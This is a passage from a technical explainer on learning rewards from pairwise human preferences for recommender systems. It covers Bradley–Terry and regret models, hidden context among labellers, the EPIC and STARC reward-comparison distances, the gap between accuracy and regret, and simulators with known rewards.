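Under the regret model, comparisons can identify the best policies whether or not the labels contain mistakes. Segments that consist entirely of best choices have zero regret, so they rank above all others, and the full ranking shows the best choice in each state. If adding a constant to the reward changes which choices are best, it now changes the comparison results too. Knox and colleagues asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare routes in a delivery game. The regret model predicted their preferences better than the summed-reward model did.

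A player can see the whole map of a delivery game, but nobody can survey hundreds of millions of videos to find the best one for Ana. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that the regret model requires the labeller's beliefs to be correct. In their example, a robot is looking for treasure on a grid, and a labeller prefers the segment in which it heads left because she wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, close to the treasure. A program that assumes she knows the real map would infer that she values the left edge for its own sake. Similarly, a labeller who wrongly thinks that cooking clips lead people to eat better could cause a reward model to treat the clips themselves as valuable.

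Marklund and Van Roy suggest scoring a segment by its summed rewards plus the labeller's estimate of what will follow. The program learns the estimate and the reward together, so a labeller's mistaken belief can affect the estimate without distorting the reward. Their proof assumes that the labeller regards the effects of any segment as temporary. This assumption fits long-term utility poorly, because a video might permanently change someone's habits.

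*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the regret and summed-reward models are equivalent in one special case, when two segments begin in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. The dispute doesn't matter for such a pair, but a platform's logs can't supply one for Ana because they record only one continuation from any moment in her life.

### When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong

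Both accounts of judgement usually come with Bradley–Terry noise, which requires log odds to add up across comparisons. The log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that one option beats another. If A beats B with log odds of 1 and B beats C with log odds of 1, A must beat C with log odds of 2, or 88% of the time. Real verdicts may not add up this way, and then no set of scores reproduces them.

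Engineers can still fit a Bradley–Terry model when its assumption fails. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training finds the closest Bradley–Terry model to the true preferences, with each pair weighted by how often labellers compared it. The learned scores therefore depend on which comparisons the engineers collected as well as on what people prefer. With more data, the fit approaches this weighted approximation rather than the true preferences. In an artificial test with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the model's assumption held and 6.6 when it didn't.

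The compromise can put the wrong option first even when the majority is right about every pair. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example with three options, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. Imagine that they are the knee video, a funny clip and a clip with no sound. The benefit of the knee video takes some thought to notice, while the missing sound is obvious. With one set of numbers from Xing's example, labellers choose as follows:

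| Comparison | Share who choose the better option |
|---|---|
| Knee video or funny clip | 60% |
| Knee video or silent clip | 60% |
| Funny clip or silent clip | 88% |

The knee video wins most of its comparisons with each of the other two clips, but the Bradley–Terry model gives the funny clip the highest score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) explain how this kind of result can arise in *Distributional Preference Learning*. When labellers compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank options by their average share of wins, a voting rule known as the Borda count. The knee video averages 60%, while the funny clip averages 64% because it wins 40% of its comparisons with the knee video and 88% of those with the silent clip.

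The example also shows that an almost even vote can mean either that two options are nearly equal in value or that one is much better in a way few labellers notice. Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate the value of the options from labellers' attention or from any habit they have, such as choosing the shorter option. For a recommender, this could hide benefits that appear only after months.

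### Pooling people who want different things

Disagreement between people causes a similar failure. Suppose 80% of labellers have healthy knees and value a football clip at 1 and the knee video at 0. The other 20% have sore knees and value the football clip at 1 and the knee video at 10. On average, the knee video is worth 2, twice as much as the football clip. But if each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, the football clip wins 58% of the comparisons, so a single reward model gives it the higher score.

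A population in which everyone mildly preferred football, by 0.34, would produce the same votes. If nobody records who has sore knees, more votes on this pair can't distinguish the two populations, even though the better video differs between them. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such unrecorded influences hidden context, and prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons that omit it.

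Pooling people's comparisons recovers the average ranking if their departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. Roughly, this means people disagree as much about one video as about any other. The knee video breaks this condition because it matters little to most people and a great deal to a few.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue that a single policy for people with different tastes should maximise the average reward across types of user. They then give an example in which the learned ranking depends on how often labellers see a third option. Two types of user are equally common, and the options have these values:

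| Option | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When the third option makes up 2% of the samples, the fitted model correctly ranks the second option above the first. When its share rises to 4%, the order flips, even with infinite data and no change in anyone's tastes. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, one third of people strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. Medium summaries rank highest even though they have the lowest average value. A feed trained this way could fill up with videos that few people either love or dislike.

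Recommenders have an advantage here over a system that gives everyone the same answer, because a reward model that takes Ana's state as input can learn that people with her viewing history value knee exercises. The problem remains for anything the state omits, such as an injury she has never searched for or whether she is at work. It also remains if hired labellers disagree about what would be good for her and the model's input doesn't identify which labeller gave each verdict.

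Engineers can look for signs of hidden context by training a model to predict a range of values for each option instead of a single number, as Siththaranjan and colleagues did. They tested it on chatbot answers that labellers had compared for either helpfulness or harmlessness. In one version of the model, the options themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in value in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data. When the researchers mixed the two sets without marking which was which, the figure fell to 53%.

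Shirali and colleagues show that pairing each comparison with another from the same person allows a partial correction, and a platform that links comparisons to accounts already has the data to do this. Asking people to rank more options may also help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning for language models, reports that pairwise comparisons can't identify a hidden mixture of labellers' tastes and that rankings of at least three options are necessary.

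### Comparing Ana's feed with Ben's

PrefRec's comparisons raise another difficulty because each one involved two people. If Ana judges only her own sessions and Ben judges only his, nothing connects her scores to his, so adding 100 to all of hers would leave both people's verdicts unchanged. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that the scores in a Bradley–Terry model are identifiable only if a chain of comparisons links all the options.

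Their scales may differ as well. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves that a labeller's verdicts depend only on the product of that person's reliability and the difference in reward. If Ana and Ben each prefer one video to another 60% of the time, both products are about 0.4. But Ana may have a reliability of 1 and a reward difference of 0.4, while Ben has a reliability of 0.5 and a difference of 0.8. The paper separates reliability from reward by having labellers judge some of the same pairs, but this works only if they share the same underlying reward, which people with different tastes do not.

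A third party can supply the missing link by judging Ana's month against Ben's, as PrefRec's scripted teacher did, but the link then reflects the third party's criterion, not anything Ana or Ben reported. PrefRec's teacher measured each session against the user's own average, so going from four videos to eight counted the same as going from 40 to 80. That convention may be sensible, but neither user's comparisons could confirm it.

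This may not matter for much of a recommender's work. Choosing a video for Ana usually takes nothing away from Ben, so the recommender only needs to rank the options for each of them separately. It does matter when one decision affects both, such as a new ranking system that would help Ana and harm Ben.

### Is a good policy enough?

One could reply that a recommender needs a good policy, not the true reward. The theorems partly support this. Skalse and colleagues find that, in a fixed environment, Bradley–Terry comparisons determine the reward well enough to compute an optimal policy.

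A wrong model of how people judge may also do less harm than expected. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) ask what happens if people judge by regret but engineers fit summed rewards. The engineers then learn an approximation of the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best choice in each state and negative for every other choice. If they learned it exactly and used it as a reward, the best policies would be the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor. The recommender wouldn't need to plan ahead, because the best video would be the one with the highest immediate score. This could explain why a method based on a poor account of human judgement often works well.

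The approximation can still fail if the best choice in some states scores slightly more than 0. This error can then act like the added constant. A policy might earn 0.1 each time it leads Ana through the same few states, and so repeat the loop forever, when ending the session would be better under the true reward.

The reply also doesn't cover errors that change which option comes first. The funny clip beats the knee video in Xing's example, and the football clip beats the knee video when labellers are pooled, so a policy that follows either reward will show the wrong video. Skalse and colleagues suggest it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies, because reinforcement learning often fails to find the best one.

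A company could not tell even from a correct ranking of feeds whether more use is good for Ana. Ten more filler videos make her evening worse if each is worth −0.5 and better if each is worth 0.5. Comparisons between segments of equal length are consistent with both values. To tell them apart, someone would have to ask Ana whether she would rather have stopped after the five good videos.

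## How is a learned reward compared with a known one?

Researchers who write the true reward themselves, as the PrefRec team did with its scripted teacher, can check a learned reward against it. They can measure how often the two rewards agree on which option is better, how closely their values correlate, and the distance between the two functions. They can also test whether both rewards rank policies in the same order, and how much true reward a policy loses when it is trained on the learned one.

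### Accuracy and correlation

Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the learned reward ranks the better option higher. Researchers usually measure it on comparisons held out from training.

Suppose a catalogue has 100 videos with true rewards from 1 to 100. A learned reward matches the true reward for 99 of them but assigns 101 to the worst video. Of the 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of videos, it misorders only the 99 that include the worst video, so its accuracy on pairs is 98%. But a recommender that always picks the video with the highest learned reward will show only the worst one.

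A reward with low accuracy can also lead to good recommendations. If a reward puts the best of 100 videos first and the other 99 in reverse order, it gets only 99 of the 4,950 pairs right, an accuracy of 2%. A recommender that shows the video with the highest reward will still show the best one. Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, but this recommender depends only on which video comes first.

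The result also depends on which pairs are in the test. If the old recommender never showed the worst video, no logged pair includes it, and the first reward's accuracy rises to 100%. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, unlimited data lead to the right preferences for the pairs that labellers compared. This guarantee doesn't extend to other pairs, and held-out comparisons from the same source have the same gaps.

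Noisy labels also limit how closely a learned reward can match them. If labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model and two returns differ by 1, even the true reward would match only 73% of their labels. Researchers who know the true reward can avoid this limit by testing whether the learned reward ranks the returns in their true order.

Correlation takes the size of the differences into account. The Pearson correlation is 1 if the learned rewards rise in a straight line with the true ones, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if they fall in a straight line. Rescaling the rewards or adding a constant does not change it. The correlation is 0.94 for the reward that puts the worst video first, so this test also fails to detect the problem.

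Potential shaping can also lower the correlation between two rewards that lead to the same best policies. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) correlated the returns of whole trajectories. Most of the shaping cancels out in these returns, but the part that remains depends on the starting state. In a task where a simulated object moved along a line from varying starting points, two equivalent rewards had a correlation of only about 0.37.

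### EPIC, step by step

Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, which removes shaping and constants before it measures correlation. The calculation has three steps.

1. Put each reward in a standard form. For a step from state s to state s′ after recommendation a, compute R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM. Here m(s) is the average reward for going from s to a random next state after a random recommendation, and M is the average of m over all states.
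2. Calculate the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen collection of steps, called the coverage distribution.
3. Convert the correlation into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

In a simple example, an app shows Ana two kinds of clip, cooking and other, and her state is the kind she watched last. Her true reward is 1 for a cooking clip and 0 for the other kind, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. One learned reward, "shaped", adds potential shaping to the true reward, where the potential Φ is −2 after a cooking clip and 0 otherwise. Another, "no repeats", wrongly gives 0 to a cooking clip that follows another.

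| Step | True | Shaped | No repeats | True, standardised | Shaped, standardised | No repeats, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other to other | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.275 |
| Other to cooking | 1 | −0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| Cooking to other | 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.225 |
| Cooking to cooking | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.225 |

For the shaped reward, m is −0.4 after other clips and 1.6 after cooking clips, so M is 0.6. The step from other clips to cooking clips becomes −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.5, the same as under the true reward.

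Before this adjustment, the correlation with the true reward is −0.37 for the shaped reward and 0.58 for the no-repeats reward, so the no-repeats reward wrongly looks better. After it, the shaped reward has a correlation of 1 and an EPIC distance of 0, while the no-repeats reward has a correlation of 0.10 and an EPIC distance of 0.67. The best policy under the shaped reward always shows cooking clips and, starting from another kind of clip, earns a true return of 10. The best policy under the no-repeats reward alternates between the two kinds and earns about 5.3.

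Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret:

regret ≤ 16K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward. K measures coverage. Neither reward's best policy may take any step more than K times as often as that step occurs in the coverage distribution. If K is 1 and γ is 0.9, a distance of 0.01 limits the regret to 1.6 times the size of the reward. But if the coverage distribution is uniform, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of possible recommendations. With 1,000 states and 1,000 videos, K can reach a billion, which makes the guarantee useless.

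The researchers also designed a reward to expose a weakness in their own measure, EPIC distance. In a simulated maze, an object had to get around a wall to reach a goal. The "Mirage" reward matched the true one except near a distant spot, where it was higher than at the goal. On steps taken at random, Mirage had a distance of 0.017 from the true reward, while a reward learned from comparisons had a distance of 0.069. But policies trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.6 for those trained on the learned reward. Random steps rarely reached the distant spot, so Mirage's error there had little effect on the distance. When the researchers mixed in steps taken by an expert, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397.

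EPIC averages over random next states, so it may need a learned reward's value for an impossible step, such as one from Ana's history to Ben's. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that these values may be inaccurate because the reward model was never trained on such steps.

### What STARC changes and guarantees

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that depend on how the environment works. The name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison. One version first replaces each reward with

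average of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s)

The average is over the states that can follow action a in state s, weighted by their probabilities. V is the expected return from a state under some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. This adjustment removes shaping and any difference between rewards that have the same average but assign different values to individual next states. The method then divides each adjusted reward by its size and measures the distance between the two.

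A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank every possible policy in the same order, including random mixtures. It also limits regret in both directions:

L × distance ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U × distance

Worst-case regret here is the largest loss in true return from switching to a policy that scores at least as high under the learned reward, divided by the gap in true return between the best and worst policies. L and U are positive constants that depend on the environment. A small distance therefore rules out a large loss, and a large distance means that some switch would cause a large one.

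EPIC offers no such guarantee, because its limit on regret depends on the size of the rewards. If every video is worth about 100 and the best policy beats the worst by only 1, a loss of 1 is small compared with the rewards, even though it is all the recommender could have gained.

Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same kind of norm. In larger environments, the distances have to be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be far off. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, although the exact distance is 0. The estimated distance between the true reward and its negative was 1.71, so the inaccurate estimates still ranked the shaped copy as closer.

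### Which differences are harmless?

These distances ignore some differences between rewards, so researchers must check that those differences are harmless for the task. For example, the two knee-video rewards above had the same average, although one rewarded finishing and the other rewarded skipping. If finishing and skipping have the same effect on what follows, STARC treats the two rewards as equivalent. That is right for choosing recommendations in the current app, but researchers must recalculate the distance if a redesign changes how many people finish.

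EPIC also ignores constants added to the reward, even though such a constant can lead a recommender to keep showing filler if sessions can end. If a test covered only steps between videos, adding 1 to every video's reward would leave a distance of zero between the original and changed rewards. Researchers can detect the difference by including the closed app as a state that earns 0 under both rewards, so that the constant no longer applies to every step.

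Both measures also ignore scale, which matters when a company adds the learned reward to advertising revenue.

### Ranking policies and training them

Researchers can also calculate the returns of several policies under both rewards and compare the rankings. Suppose five recommenders each show random videos from a different fifth of the 100-video catalogue, with average true rewards of 10.5, 30.5, 50.5, 70.5 and 90.5. The learned reward that puts the worst video first raises only the lowest average, to 15.5, so the ranking stays the same. But a sixth recommender, trained to maximise the learned reward, would rank first under that reward and last under the true one. A test of policy rankings therefore needs to include policies trained on the learned reward.

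The most direct test is to train a policy on the learned reward and measure its true return. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compare the gain with that from training on the true reward:

share of gain = (return after training on learned reward − starting return) / (return after training on true reward − starting return)

A learned reward can be compared with a known one by training a policy on each and calculating what share of the improvement from the true reward the learned one achieves. If a policy's return starts at 4, reaches 10 after training on the true reward and reaches 7 after training on the learned one, the share is 0.5. All three returns are measured with the true reward. A negative share means that training on the learned reward made the policy worse.

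As with PrefRec's scores, the training affects this result. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the algorithm, the network and the amount of computation as possible influences, and notes that it is unclear which choices matter most. The result also applies only to the environment where the test took place. When Gleave and colleagues moved the wall in their maze, policies trained on the reward learned from comparisons still did well, with an average return of −5.0, compared with −6.6 for policies trained on the true reward. Before the wall moved, their EPIC tests had found the learned reward close to the true one.

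### When low error still allows high regret

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that a learned reward can fit its data well and still lead to bad choices. The paper assumes Bradley–Terry comparisons and a true reward that is a weighted sum of known features. As the number of comparisons n grows, the error of the fitted reward shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, but this error is weighted toward differences that the comparisons tested often. For every n, there are cases in which always picking the option with the highest learned reward loses at least 0.1 in true reward on average.

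A learned reward can have a small average error and still lead to bad recommendations if the error is on a rare item. Suppose the worst video makes up one in 10,000 recommendations in the data. Its learned reward is 100 too high, and every other reward is right. The mean squared error is 100² / 10,000 = 1, which seems small on a scale from 1 to 100. But a recommender that maximizes the learned reward shows the worst video every time and loses 99 points.

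Low error does rule out high regret when the data cover the relevant choices well. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, use this kind of argument for single recommendations. A recommender picks the wrong video only if it underrates the best one or overrates the one it picks, so its loss is at most the sum of the two errors. If neither the best policy nor the learned one shows any video more than C times as often as the data did, then

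regret ≤ 2√(C × mean squared error)

If all 100 videos are equally common in the data, C is at most 100, and a mean squared error of 1 limits regret to 20. In the example with the rare video, C is at least 10,000, so the limit is at least 200, more than the whole range of true rewards. Lee and colleagues subtract each user's average before measuring the error, because adding the same amount to all of Ana's options doesn't change which is best for her.

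A pessimistic policy, which discounts options with little data, can also help. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions about coverage, the regret of such a policy does fall in proportion to 1/√n. Suppose the recommender subtracts 90 from the rare video's learned reward of 101 but only 3 from the best video's 100. It then compares 11 with 97 and picks the best video.

### Does accuracy predict how well training goes?

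Most tests of this question have used language models, with a reward model that scores written answers. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the preference labels reversed, then treated each in turn as the true reward and compared the others with it. They used the reward models in best-of-n sampling, where a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, and in PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the language model to score higher on the reward.

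The rank correlation between accuracy and the share of gain was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results. Accuracy predicted PPO results better when the test pairs set highly ranked answers against middling ones, and best-of-n results better when they set middling answers against poor ones. PPO pushes the policy further towards high-scoring answers, so mistakes near the top matter more for PPO.

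Later benchmarks also show mixed results. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark strongly predicted results for best-of-n sampling, but that results for reinforcement learning also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same model family. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on the preferences of individual users, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with the quality of the resulting policy than those of other benchmarks.

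Accuracy was a much worse guide to the true gain in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, where Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with 13 different reward models and used another reward model as the truth. The rank correlation between accuracy and the true gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even with versions of accuracy that ignored some harmless mistakes. Wen and colleagues' reward models differed mainly in label noise, which may be why accuracy was a better guide in their experiment.

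One explanation is that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. PPO is a policy gradient method, which makes an option more likely when it scores above the policy's current average. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can make such training arbitrarily slow if it barely separates the options the policy is likely to choose. For instance, a reward model might score ordinary videos far above spam but almost the same as one another. A recommender that already avoids spam would learn little from it. The paper also proves that a reward model with an accuracy of at most 2 divided by the number of options can lead to faster progress. With 100 videos, that limit is 2%, which is the accuracy of the reward that put the best video first and reversed the rest.

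The effect of a mistake also depends on how the policy learns. Shang and colleagues prove that errors about sufficiently unlikely options have little effect on policy gradient training over a limited time. A policy gradient method may never promote the rare video in the earlier example, because it gives little weight to options it rarely chooses. But a recommender that scores the whole catalogue and shows the top result will find that video immediately.

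Some errors in the reward even help training. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best option had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. The mediocre option was initially more likely to be chosen than the best one, so training on the true reward stalled at the mediocre option. Training on a reward that wrongly gave the mediocre option −1 led straight to the best one.

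### Which measure supports which claim

Researchers with a known reward can choose their test according to what they want to claim.

| Claim about the learned reward | Measure | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts the labeller's verdicts | Accuracy | New users, and pairs that include rare and high-scoring items |
| It has the same numbers | Mean squared error | Steps that both old and new policies would take |
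| It has the same numbers up to harmless changes | EPIC | Broad coverage, including the closed app if sessions can end |
| It ranks all policies in the same order | STARC | The probabilities of what happens next in the app where the policies will run |
| It ranks a shortlist of policies in the same order | Rank correlation of returns | A shortlist that includes policies trained on the learned reward |
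| It leads to the same best policy | Regret after training | Repeated runs, with the same algorithm also trained on the true reward |

Correlation between individual rewards is useful as a quick check but doesn't establish any of these claims.

If regret is low but the EPIC distance is large, the recommender may work well now but fail when the app changes. If the distance is small but regret is high, the researchers should check whether training on the true reward also fails. If it does, the problem probably lies in the training algorithm. If it succeeds, the trained policy may have reached steps that the distance test barely covered, as happened with Mirage.

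## What do simulators with a known reward show?

All of these measures need a true reward for comparison, and nobody has one for a real user. Researchers can instead write a reward themselves, build simulated users who act on it, and hide it from the program that has to learn it. Xue and colleagues did part of this with PrefRec's scripted teacher, but they did not measure how closely the learned rewards matched the teacher's rule.

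### How to run the experiment

1. Write down the reward. For Ana, it might be 1 for a good video, −0.5 for a filler video and 0 once she has closed the app.
2. Decide how simulated users behave, including how they choose from a feed, what makes them leave, and whether their tastes change.
3. Generate sessions, pair them up, and pick the winner of each pair by a stated rule, such as the Bradley–Terry model.
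4. Fit a reward model to the comparisons alone.
5. Measure recovery, for example by EPIC distance or by regret after training.

The first run should satisfy every assumption the method makes, and each later run should break one of them. For example, the labeller might make a different kind of mistake, half the users might want something different from the rest, or tastes might drift. If recovery fails in only one run, the researchers know which assumption the method depends on.

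Other papers use the same design to test methods of evaluating recommenders. *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results* (2020) generates a complete record of which items simulated users like, then samples purchases from it. It scores each recommender against both the purchases and the complete record. It can also score an "oracle" that always recommends items the user really likes. If the oracle scores badly against the purchases, the test is flawed. *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (2023) varies how preferences become ratings. Its simulation starts with a true preference, adds random noise and converts the result to "dislike", "like" or "superlike", so a different interface changes the ratings but not the underlying preferences.

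### Synthetic preferences on a grid

Knox and colleagues ran the experiment on 100 versions of their delivery game, in which a van crosses a grid of up to 150 cells to reach a destination. Each version had its own true reward. A program compared random three-step segments by either their total reward or their regret. Each reward model learned from labels that matched its assumption, so both had ideal conditions.

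The researchers calculated the best policy for each learned reward directly, which avoids the doubts about the optimiser that affect PrefRec's scores. They measured each policy's true return on a scale where random moves score 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, and counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal.

| Comparisons | Near-optimal grids out of 100: summed rewards | Near-optimal grids out of 100: regret |
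|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 | 51 |
| 10 | 52 | 66 |
| 30 | 73 | 83 |
| 100 | 80 | 90 |
| 300 | 86 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 95 |
| 3,000 | 91 | 96 |

The paper doesn't specify whether these counts come from noisy or error-free labels, but the regret model did better with both kinds of label at every amount of data. The difference was statistically significant with ten or more comparisons.

With three comparisons, the summed-reward model found a near-optimal policy in 41 grids. Three comparisons can't determine a reward with several unknown weights, so many of the grids must have been easy, and a good policy on an easy grid is weak evidence that the learned reward is right. The model still failed in nine grids after 3,000 comparisons that fitted its assumption exactly. PrefRec had 20,000 comparisons, but its reward model had to learn from 253 input numbers instead of a few kinds of cell.

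Knox and colleagues then tested cases where some of the assumptions did not hold. Each model did worse when it learned from the other's labels than from its own. The standard model, which uses summed rewards, did better on regret labels than the regret model did on summed-reward labels. This is mildly encouraging for engineers who use the standard model on people who judge by regret.

Some tests also involved chance. On ten small grids for each set of rewards, the van could take a safe exit worth 50 or a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing. Each reward model learned from 3,000 comparisons.

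| Win | Lose | Summed rewards, error-free labels | Summed rewards, noisy labels | Regret, either kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −50 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 | −1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 1,000 | −50 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 | −1,000 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The first two rows are easy. In the first, even winning the gamble is worse than taking the safe exit. In the second, the gamble averages 49.5, so either choice is near-optimal. The last two rows pose the same problem as the earlier choice between a safe clip and an unusual one, and the summed-reward model failed on them every time with error-free labels.

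In theory, noise should help, but it did so in only one of the two hard cases. It probably failed in the other because the rewards were too far apart. Even with a reward gap of 50, a Bradley–Terry labeller would choose the worse option only about once in 5 × 10²¹ comparisons, so 3,000 labels would contain no mistakes to learn from. This doesn't explain why noise helped in the first case.

Knox and colleagues also varied segment length from 1 to 20 steps on 30 grids. The summed-reward model generally did better with longer segments, and at 20 steps with error-free labels the two models performed about equally well. PrefRec's segments had 100 steps, so the choice between these models may matter less for PrefRec than the three-step results suggest.

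A variant of the design uses human labellers but keeps the reward known. Knox and colleagues taught people the rewards of one delivery task as dollar amounts and kept 1,812 preferences from the 50 people who showed they understood the task. With all the preferences, the summed-reward model and the regret model both led to near-optimal policies. But when the researchers removed the pairs that included a segment ending early, the summed-reward model's score fell to −12.7, while the regret model scored 0.999. The remaining pairs could not reveal an added constant like the one that keeps Ana watching filler.

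### When tastes change

The rewards on the grids stayed fixed, but a feed may change what its users like. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect the feed to keep showing them. Each user's taste and each item is a direction on a circle. An item is worth 1 to a user if it points the same way as their taste, 0 if at right angles and −1 if it points the opposite way. Users choose from a feed by a rule that extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options.

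The researchers generated 10,000 sessions of ten choices each and trained a neural network on 7,500 of them. They gave the network the feeds, the choices and the rule that connected tastes to choices, but never the tastes themselves. The network had to estimate each user's next taste. The researchers compared its estimates on the remaining sessions with those of an oracle that also had the exact rule for how tastes change.

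The network did about as well as the oracle, even when the researchers gave it a mildly wrong choice rule, which misjudged how consistently users with different tastes choose. A more seriously wrong rule gave worse results. The network also predicted choices less well when its rule was wrong. A company could look for this sign in real data, where it can observe choices but not tastes.

The researchers also used the network to score recommenders by the value of the items users chose. Each score added together the value under users' current tastes, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. The researchers trained some recommenders only for value under current tastes and others for all three.

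| Users in training | Trained for | True score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original simulated users | Current tastes | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Original simulated users | All three | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Network's imitation of them | Current tastes | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Network's imitation of them | All three | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The estimates place both recommenders trained on all three values well above the other two, but they reverse the order of the top two, although Carroll and colleagues emphasise that the estimates preserve the order of the policies. The largest error is for the recommender trained on the imitation users for current tastes alone, whose estimated score is more than twice its true score. A company could not detect that error without access to the true tastes.

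The data were also easier to learn from than a platform's logs would be. Half the sessions came from a recommender that chose feeds at random, and the other half from one that showed an even mix of everything 80% of the time. A real recommender mostly shows Ana what it predicts she will choose, so its logs contain much less about her reaction to anything else.

### Explanations of known quality

Another way to check a reward model is to give it inputs whose order of quality is known in advance. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reason4Rec* for a recommender that explains why a user might like a product before predicting the star rating. The reward model that judges these explanations was trained on 8,000 user-product pairs to predict a user's rating from the user's own review. A good explanation should therefore lead the model to nearly the same rating as the review does.

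They tested it on explanations that should resemble the review less and less. The table gives the average error in predicted star ratings for music and books on Amazon.

| Text given to the reward model | Music | Books |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own review | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Explanation inferred from the review | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Explanation inferred from past reviews, with the true rating as a hint | 0.49 | 0.52 |
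| Explanation inferred from past reviews alone | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| No explanation | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The errors rise in the expected order for the four kinds of text, but this may partly reflect how much each text reveals about the rating. ChatGPT wrote the hinted explanations after seeing the rating. It was instructed not to mention the number, but an enthusiastic tone would be enough to indicate a high rating. The reward model had also trained on reviews, so reviews were the input most like its training data.

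Fang and colleagues fitted their model to ratings, not comparisons, so it predicts reported satisfaction with a single product. A similar test could work for a model fitted to comparisons. Engineers could take sessions that Ana had rated, replace a quarter, then half, then all of the good videos with filler, and check whether the learned return falls each time.

### What the common simulators count as reward

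Most research on reinforcement learning for recommenders uses ready-made simulators. Three of the best known are RecSim, a configurable platform from Google; Virtual Taobao, which imitates shoppers on the Chinese marketplace Taobao; and KuaiSim, which imitates users of short-video apps. *Beyond Action Imitation* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes all three as models of observable actions such as clicks, skips and purchases.

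KuaiSim is a simulator built from KuaiRand, a set of short-video logs. Separate parts predict a user's response to each video, when the user leaves, and how many days pass before the user returns (*Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks*, 2024). *AURO* (2023) fits a simulator of this kind by maximizing the likelihood of the logged responses and return times. The reward in these simulators is therefore some form of engagement. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) uses clicks and likes as the reward, and reports that simulated clicks varied little from user to user. A reward model could score well on such clicks while learning almost nothing about individual taste.

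RecSim can model more than clicks. It draws users and items from distributions that the researcher specifies, and both can have hidden features. *FedSlate* (2024) uses RecSim's best-known scenario, in which "chocolate" items are enticing but lower a user's satisfaction over time, while "kale" items are duller but raise it. The recommender sees only a noisy signal of satisfaction. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objects that RecSim's users and items are too simple, and that without enough data its starting distributions are probably inaccurate.

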